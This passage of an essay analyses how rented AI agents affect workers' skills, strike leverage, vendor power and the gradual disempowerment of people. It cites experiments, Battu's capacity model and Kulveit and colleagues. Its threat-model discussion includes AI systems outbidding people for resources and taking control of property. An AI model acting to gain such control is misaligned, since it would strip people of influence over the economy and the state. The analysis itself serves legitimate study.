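Suppose the vendor raises its prices until agents cost $5.50 an invoice, 40 cents more than clerks. A firm that kept its ten clerks can switch back at once. A firm that dismissed them has to recruit and train ten people at $12,000 each, or $120,000 in total, to save $50,000 a year. Recouping that would take 2.4 years, so the firm will probably stay with the agents if prices might fall again. Renting agents removes the hysteresis that comes from owning equipment, but dismissing the clerks can create it again because, like buying a machine, it is hard to reverse.

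Former employees may also cost more than before. Among people in SHL's survey whose employers had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial raise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 8% refused to return at all. In the invoice example, a 10% raise would bring the clerks' cost to $5.58 an invoice, making the agents cheaper again.

New employees can't fully replace the old ones if much of what the old ones knew was never written down. A clerk may know that one supplier sends every invoice twice, or whom to call when an order number is missing. Experts told Bussewitz that firms often document even bookkeeping procedures poorly. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the loss of expertise and judgment that remains after an organization removes an AI system.

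Even people who stay with the firm can lose skills they no longer use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away routine work but leaves people to step in when something goes wrong, so they have to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

The slowest damage comes from hiring fewer beginners. Suppose a firm has 20 experts, two of whom retire each year, and it takes on two trainees a year who need five years to become experts. The firm then hires no trainees for three years. The number of experts stays at 20 for the first five years, because earlier trainees are still finishing. It starts to fall in the sixth year, two years after hiring has resumed, and drops to 14 by the end of the eighth. It stays there unless the firm trains more than two people a year. Payroll data already show fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, so some occupations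 may be in the early part of this sequence.

### What AI help does to skills

The best evidence on skills comes from experiments in which some people use AI and then everyone takes a test without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom had a GPT-4 tutor for math practice. Those students did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse than the others on a later exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no measurable loss on the exam.

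An experiment by Shen and Tamkin is closer to office work. Professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools, either with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average engineer in the AI group did worse than about three-quarters of the other group.

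*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, 191 of them with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. The people who had been able to use it did worse on these and gave up more easily. Across trials of this kind with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

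However, Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may have preferred explanations. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help later gave 3.42 correct answers a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but the people who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with.

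Most of these experiments involve people learning something new, and few last more than a few weeks. They are therefore better evidence about trainees than about whether a clerk with 20 years' experience will forget the job. Fan concludes that the experiments can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. They do suggest that a trainee who tries an invoice before seeing the agent's answer will learn more than one who only approves answers.

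### A point of no return

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models what could happen if such losses build up. Adaptive capacity, z, is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain it through practice, s, such as diagnosing problems and testing solutions themselves. AI that supplies answers reduces practice:

s = s₀ − α × a

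Here a is the intensity of AI use, s₀ is the amount of practice without AI, and α is how strongly AI displaces it. Capacity then changes at the rate

η × s × z^γ × (1 − z) − ρ × (1 − s) × z

The first term is the capacity that practice builds, at a speed set by η, and the second is the capacity that people lose when they don't practice, at a speed set by ρ. Because the exponent γ is greater than 1, rebuilding has increasing returns, so an hour of practice achieves more in a team that still has mentors and good routines. If γ is 2, a team with a tenth of full capacity has a z^γ of a hundredth.

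With the values Battu uses for illustration (η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6), the formula gives these results:

| AI use (a) | Practice (s) | Level at which capacity can hold steady | Minimum capacity needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| More than 0.583 | Less than 0.50 | None | No amount is enough |

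If AI use stays above 0.583, human capacity is eventually lost, however high it was at the start. The less capacity remains, the further a workforce must cut its AI use to recover. A workforce whose capacity has fallen to 0.2 will recover if it cuts AI use to 0.25, but not if it cuts only to 0.5. If capacity falls below about 0.05, the workforce won't recover even if it stops using AI completely.

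People may not notice the loss of capacity while the work stays familiar. In the model, the chance of escaping an outdated routine is roughly proportional to e^(−b/z), where b is the difficulty of the change and z is human capacity. If b is 1, a fall in capacity from 0.8 to 0.4 makes escape 3.5 times less likely, and a further fall to 0.2 makes it another 12 times less likely.

Increasing returns make the low state permanent. If each experienced clerk could train one newcomer a year no matter how few were left, γ would be 1, and a department that had given up AI could grow back from a single experienced clerk. Battu doesn't estimate γ or the other constants from data, so the model shows only that a trap is possible.

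The trap also assumes that no trained people join from outside. With Battu's numbers, a steady inflow of trained people worth just 0.2% of full capacity per unit of time would eventually restore a workforce that had stopped using AI. A single firm can usually hire a few experts from other firms, as Ford did. If every firm has automated the same work, there may be no one to hire, so the model fits a whole occupation better than it fits one firm.

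AI doesn't have to reduce practice. If it prompts people for their own diagnosis first, or suggests several possibilities for them to test, α can be negative, meaning that capacity rises with AI use. The mathematics tutor that gave hints is a possible example, although it only avoided a measurable loss.

### People who never start training

People may stop learning a job long before agents can do it. Suppose a course costs $40,000, including lost pay, and raises a person's earnings by $10,000 a year for as long as the job exists. If the interest rate is 5% and h is the yearly chance that the job disappears, the course is worth

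$10,000 ÷ (0.05 + h)

That is $200,000 with no risk and $40,000 with a risk of 20% a year, so anyone who expects a higher risk should not take the course. This is anticipatory disinvestment, and it depends on what people expect, whether or not they are right. Employers can make the same calculation about apprentices.

Such expectations can be partly self-fulfilling, because a shortage of trained people gives firms another reason to use agents. But a shortage also raises pay, which makes training more attractive. If the course raised earnings by $20,000 a year, it would be worthwhile at any risk up to 45%. Even with higher pay, though, people would still need years to qualify.

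Radiology shows how much harm a wrong forecast could do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Demand for radiologists is now at a record high, and hospitals would be badly short of them if medical schools had taken his advice. There is little direct evidence on how many people are now avoiding training because of AI. The payroll data don't distinguish between young people no longer applying and employers no longer hiring.

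### Paying for a reserve

A firm can reverse automation only if enough people can still do the work, either because they do some of it regularly or because someone pays them to stay in practice. In the invoice example, agents save $3 on each of 125,000 invoices, or $375,000 a year. Keeping two clerks to process 25,000 invoices by hand would cost $75,000 of that saving. If the firm chose those invoices at random, the clerks would see the same kinds of problems as the agents, and the firm could use their results to test the agents. If the firm stopped the agents, the clerks couldn't take over all the work immediately, but they could handle urgent payments and train new staff.

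If these clerks would save the firm $500,000 in a breakdown, they are worth keeping only if the yearly chance of a breakdown is above 15%. Many firms would reasonably decide that the chance is lower. Paying former clerks to come back for a few days' practice each quarter would be cheaper, but they would be slower when the firm needed them.

Firms are likely to keep too small a reserve of trained staff, because some of the benefit goes to others. A competitor can hire the clerks a firm has trained, and suppliers also gain if payments continue during a breakdown. Each firm would rather rely on people trained elsewhere, which fails if they all do. Similarly, users in Battu's model adopt too much AI because they give less weight than society does to the capacity they lose. Workers could keep up their skills at their own expense, but they have little reason to if they expect the job to disappear.

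Governments could require essential services to work without agents for a few days a year, or help pay for apprenticeships. Similarly, aviation regulators already make airlines train pilots regularly for emergencies that most will never face, and passengers pay for the training through their fares.

Some large firms may pay for training themselves. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Work AI Handed Back* that IBM is tripling its hiring of graduates even though its AI agent answers 94% of employees' personnel questions. A company of that size can promote the people it trains and so keep much of the benefit. A small firm is more likely to lose a clerk it trains to a competitor, so public money for training would probably make the most difference at small firms.

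## What faster automation means for gradual disempowerment

Keeping people trained also matters outside the firm, because employers and governments that need people's work have a reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment on this dependence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways people influence economies and states. Explicit control is deliberate, as when people vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Implicit control comes from economies and states depending on people, and nobody has to exercise it. For example, a state funded by taxes on wages does better if its people are healthy, educated and employed, whatever its leaders think of them.

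Work supports both kinds of control. Pay for labor is about 60% of American output and consumer spending is about 70%, so people get most of their income by working, and the economy mostly serves people with income to spend. If AI did the work, people would have less labor to withhold and less money to spend. States have also needed people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies, and even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil money and can be less responsive to their citizens.

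Gradual disempowerment can happen without an AI system seizing power and, at first, without anyone getting poorer. In the milder outcome, people live well but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities. Governments might not prevent this, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying.

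### Where renting comes in

Elasticity most closely matches what Kulveit and colleagues call "scalability asymmetries". AI is easy to copy and can work without rest and in any country, so investors favor firms that rely on it. Renting extends this advantage to firms that own no computers.

Faster automation also adds to competitive pressure. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to rivals that don't, and it has less time to respond if they can rent agents this week instead of raising $1.4 million for a machine. Finally, Kulveit and colleagues point to "governance gaps". Employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, but few equivalent rules apply to the use of AI, and a firm can expand its use of agents much faster than a legislature can write new rules.

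But the paper's argument depends on how much human work AI eventually replaces. It would still apply if the capital brake remained, so that every firm had to buy its agents outright and the transition took 50 years. "Gradual" contrasts with a sudden AI takeover and may not mean slow. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the process could take only a few years.

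### The argument from speed

An argument that elasticity makes disempowerment more likely therefore needs premises of its own:

1. AI agents shorten the transition from human work to AI work.
2. Laws, unions and tax systems adapt at a roughly fixed pace.
3. Workers lose bargaining power as they become easier to replace.
4. Workers need that power to win new protections.

If these are all true, fast automation can end the period in which people are able to act before they have acted.

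Levy Yeyati's adoption curves show how this could happen. Automation takes 7.3 years to go from 10% to 50% complete on the slow path, and 2.2 years on the fast one. Suppose workers begin to campaign at 10%, lose their leverage at 50% and need three years to win a new law. They would have enough time on the slow path but not on the fast one, unless they started earlier or won the law more quickly. Starting at 2%, for example, would give them 3.9 years even on the fast path.

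Agents probably shorten the transition, but by less than their rental terms suggest, because firms still need time to integrate them. AI use is spreading faster than cloud computing did, yet few firms report job losses. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects AI to look like ordinary automation at first, with new jobs replacing old ones, and to displace people much more broadly perhaps five years later. If so, we can't tell much from today's mild effects about how much time people will have later.

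The idea that institutions adapt at a fixed pace is weaker, though some are certainly slow. In November 2023, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, asked the International Court of Justice whether a 1948 convention protects the right to strike. The court said yes two and a half years later, on May 21, 2026 (Bogg, 2026, *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*). The labor lawyer Vogt writes that workers' organizations had waited 14 years for the opinion. Poynter (2026) reports that staff at the news organization ProPublica began negotiating their first contract in December 2023 and still didn't have one in April 2026, when they went on strike for a day, partly over AI.

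Hollywood's writers moved much faster. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), they made generative AI a central issue in their 2023 strike, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and won protection for their credits and work. The agreement didn't settle whether studios may train AI on their scripts. Spain acted even earlier, with a 2021 law that gave employees' representatives the right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect hiring and working conditions.

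Institutions can therefore move quickly when someone can make delay expensive, as the writers did by stopping work. This makes the argument from speed more worrying, because if replacement weakens workers, the institutions that adapt under pressure from them may do so more slowly just when they need to adapt faster.

### Strikes when replacement labor is available on demand

A strike works by making it expensive for an employer to refuse workers' demands. Suppose the ten clerks who process 500 invoices a day stop work. Late payments and delayed deliveries cost the firm $8,000 a day, but it saves $2,400 in pay, so the strike costs it $5,600 a day.

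Now suppose the firm can rent agents that handle the easiest 70% of the invoices. Delays to the other 30% cost the firm $2,400 a day, the same amount it saves by not paying the striking clerks. The strike now costs the firm only the agents' fees and the time managers spend checking the work, about $530 a day, while the clerks still lose $2,400.

An invoice machine couldn't have weakened the strike this way, because no firm would spend $1.4 million on equipment to get through three weeks. The agents don't have to be good enough to replace the clerks permanently. A firm that already uses agents for some invoices is in the strongest position because it has already paid for the set-up, while one that starts from nothing may not get its agents working before the strike ends.

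Employers have begun to try this, mostly in journalism. Vogt and Subasinghe, lawyers who work for labor organizations, describe a strike at The Guardian in late 2024, when journalists noticed "weird" headlines and found that managers had used AI to write them. A few weeks earlier, when technology workers at The New York Times went on strike, the chief executive of the AI company Perplexity offered the publisher his company's services. He later said he meant technical support, not replacing journalists or engineers, but technical support was the strikers' job. According to People's World, the union at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette filed a grievance in 2024 over the paper's use of AI to do union members' work during a long strike.

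None of these accounts shows that AI decided the outcome of a strike, and writing headlines is a small part of what a newsroom does. At Boston University, administrators suggested using generative AI to give feedback on assignments while graduate instructors were on strike. In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that the university did so, and Reiber, who had helped organize the union, had no reason to play down the threat. The university did benefit from controlling the online course system, because it could lock strikers out and give their materials to someone else. An employer whose clerks keep all their records on its servers has a similar advantage, whether it replaces the clerks with people or AI agents.

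Reiber and colleagues also point out that most employers who could replace their workers with AI would probably do so before a strike began. AI strikebreaking may therefore matter mainly while agents are good enough to cover for workers during a strike but not to take over their jobs permanently. After that, workers could not strike because they would already have lost those jobs.

Until then, some workers may gain power. If three people and a set of agents process all 125,000 invoices a year, those three can stop as much work as ten clerks once could, as long as nobody else can do their part. Workers with physical jobs also keep more leverage. American dockworkers, who went on strike in 2024 and fought automation (Fortune, 2024), do work that an employer can't replace by renting software for a few weeks.

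Over a longer period, firms may automate first where workers would lose the most pay. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo finding that automation tends to target tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. This extra pay can come from bargaining power, but it can also come from knowledge that is useful to only one firm.

The law may not protect strikers from automation. In the United States, an employer can hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions, but Gantt, a Harvard law student, finds it unclear whether the employer may permanently automate their jobs. Gantt proposes requiring the employer to prove a legitimate business reason for doing so. This would address permanent automation, but a firm could still rent agents for the length of the strike and cancel them afterwards.

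### Whether protection depends on leverage at work

People without jobs can also win protection. Retired people have no work to withhold, yet many governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Most countries limit children's working hours, though children can't vote. But both groups depend on support from other people, many of whom work, and most workers expect to retire one day. Protection would be much harder to win in a society where few people work.

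Bargaining with one employer can't solve the whole problem. In their model of layoffs and lost demand, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that severance pay makes a firm automate less, but that the harm to other firms remains unless the severance replaces all the income workers lose. A clerk who earned $60,000 and recovers 30% of that elsewhere would have to be paid $42,000 a year, which is all the firm saves by replacing the clerk with an $18,000 agent. Few unions could win that much, so workers would need laws as well as contracts, and therefore political power.

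Zvi doubts that people's political power comes from paying taxes, and thinks it depends more on their ability to strike, rebel or not be there to do the work. If that is right, the loss of leverage at work matters a great deal, though it matters much less if votes are enough to preserve people's power.

### Income and votes without work

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could keep their influence after wages disappear, because they would still own the capital. Companies' profits would go to human shareholders, whose AI advisers could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition would push those wages down toward the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. The essay therefore predicts that power will concentrate among a few people. It rates that outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people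 want, as about ten times more likely than every human losing power while AI does what people want.

A slower transition would barely help clerks replace their wages with investment income, because most workers couldn't save enough at either speed. At a 4% return, a clerk needs $1.5 million of capital to replace a $60,000 income. Saving $6,000 a year would produce $24,000 in four years and $90,000 in 15, before interest.

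Replies to the essay add that owners depend on the state to protect their property. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have no other means of support. Ownership may also bring income without control. For example, Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it spends them. Another commenter objects that British kings lost their power through open conflict, in which Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another. People might likewise notice and resist if AI systems began to take control of their property. Zvi expects many owners to give up control willingly, because those who let AI act alone will earn more than those who interfere.

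Relying on votes raises a similar problem. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone else, people depend on a government that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. The outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its large oil revenue. This suggests that rights are safer if people establish them before the state stops needing their taxes, which is a reason to care about timing.

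### Whether sudden loss is easier to resist

Fast automation gives people less time to respond, but it may also alarm them sooner. A thousand layoffs in one month are more likely to make the news than a thousand vacancies that employers never fill.

The reaction in 2026 gives this objection some support. Besides the ProPublica strike, Hyundai's workers walked out over AI robots, according to Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won't Strike, So Hyundai's Workers Did It First* (2026). Muñoz Lozano's *Huelga en Italia exige medidas ante uso de automatización e IA* (2026) reports that outsourced customer service and office workers in Italy struck in November for measures to limit job losses and regulate AI. In the United States, at least, people began to protest without waiting for mass displacement.

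These strikes show that workers are alarmed, but not yet that striking works. The strikers also have jobs and mostly belong to unions. Renting lets firms automate in small steps, often by hiring fewer beginners, and young people who haven't been hired have no employer to strike against. Leicht argues that if AI creates new jobs in its early years, people who warned of broad displacement will seem to have been wrong, and politicians may stop listening to them shortly before the displacement happens.

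*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for optimism on the grounds that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and fix it with AI's help. Elastic AI labor weakens this argument to the extent that it speeds up automation. The worst pattern for workers would be years of small steps that attract little attention, followed by a new model that lets many firms replace people at once.

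### Whether the pace matters if the endpoint is the same

If AI will eventually do nearly all work, a slower transition may only postpone the loss of human influence. Protections that workers win in 2028 will be of little use in 2050 if governments and companies can by then ignore them without consequences.

The argument from speed therefore depends on protections outlasting the power that people used to win them. A union contract may not, because it expires after a few years and the union then has to negotiate from a weaker position. A constitutional right or a widely held ownership stake is harder to take away, because it has to be done openly and many people would object. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state would have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties once it depended less on its people. Extra time is valuable mainly if people use it to secure the more durable protections.

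The endpoint probably matters more than the pace, but the pace can affect which endpoint a society reaches. The loss of skills can also affect this, because a society that no longer has people who can do the work can't credibly threaten to go back to human labor.

### When the provider can stop the work

When a firm replaces its clerks with AI agents, much of the clerks' power to stop its work passes to the company that provides the agents.

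When the clerks went on strike without agents to replace them, they gave up $2,400 a day in pay, and the firm lost $5,600 a day. If the vendor cut off the agents after the clerks had left, it would give up $260 a day in fees, and the firm would lose about $7,700 a day until it found a substitute. The clerks also had to agree to act together and live without pay, while a few executives at the vendor can suspend a customer's account.

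More often, a provider would use this power to raise its price. The agents cost $2.10 an invoice, including 52 cents in fees, compared with $5.10 for clerks. If there were no other vendor, the fee could rise to $3.52 before a firm that still had its clerks switched back to them. A firm that had let its clerks go would also have to recruit and train new ones, which would add 24 cents an invoice over four years, so it would accept a fee of up to $3.76, about seven times the original fee.

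Competition reduces this power. Suppose another vendor charges 52 cents, and moving to it means repeating the whole $60,000 set-up, which lasts three years. The firm then has reason to leave if its current vendor charges more than about 68 cents. Models that a firm can run on computers of its choice set a similar limit. A vendor that cut off customers without good reason would also scare away others.

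The danger is greater if there are few vendors, or if they all depend on the same data centers. Cloud companies also have power over the vendors, since AI companies mostly rent their computing capacity. If a government runs its tax office on rented agents, a company, or the foreign state where the company is based, could interrupt tax collection. Providers could also influence strikes by offering employers extra capacity, as Perplexity's chief executive seemed to do, or by refusing to supply it.

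### What could preserve human leverage

Wider ownership would give people income that doesn't depend on their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments could tax AI, distribute the money to everyone, and require people to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then depend less on the government deciding each year to pay them. But their ownership stakes would have to be very large to provide much income. If AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profit and America's roughly 260 million adults owned 30% of those companies, each adult's share of the profit would be about $1,150 a year.

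Another option is to reserve some decisions for people. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* discusses a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible, if society keeps enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests. Society gives up some output to do this, and the loss grows over time. High wages also increase the incentive to automate any work the law doesn't protect.

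A rule can preserve leverage even if it saves few jobs. If the law required a person to approve every payment, 500 invoices a day at two minutes each would keep about two people busy, and those two could stop all payments by refusing to approve them. At ten seconds each, one person could approve them all in an hour and a half, but without really checking them. Zvi expects required oversight to decay this way, because people who slow the AI down or argue with it risk losing their jobs.

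Governments will also need taxes that don't depend on wages. Replacing the ten clerks with agents and part-time checkers cuts the firm's wage bill by about $475,000 a year and raises its profit by $375,000. If wages and profits were both taxed at 25%, the government would lose $119,000 in wage taxes and gain $94,000 in profit taxes. A tax on agents could make up the difference, but a state that relied on such taxes would need its citizens less. If citizens owned shares in AI companies and the government taxed their dividends, some of the money would reach the state through its citizens, though not from their work.

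Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps, since companies would have strong reasons to get around them and countries that adopted them might fall behind those that didn't. A limit on replacing strikers with AI agents may be one of the easier ones to enforce, because vendors bill by use and their records would show whether an employer's use of agents jumped on the day its workers walked out. The ILO's committee on freedom of association accepts replacements for strikers only in essential services or an acute national crisis. It hasn't yet considered a case involving AI, but Vogt and Subasinghe argue that the same rule should apply.
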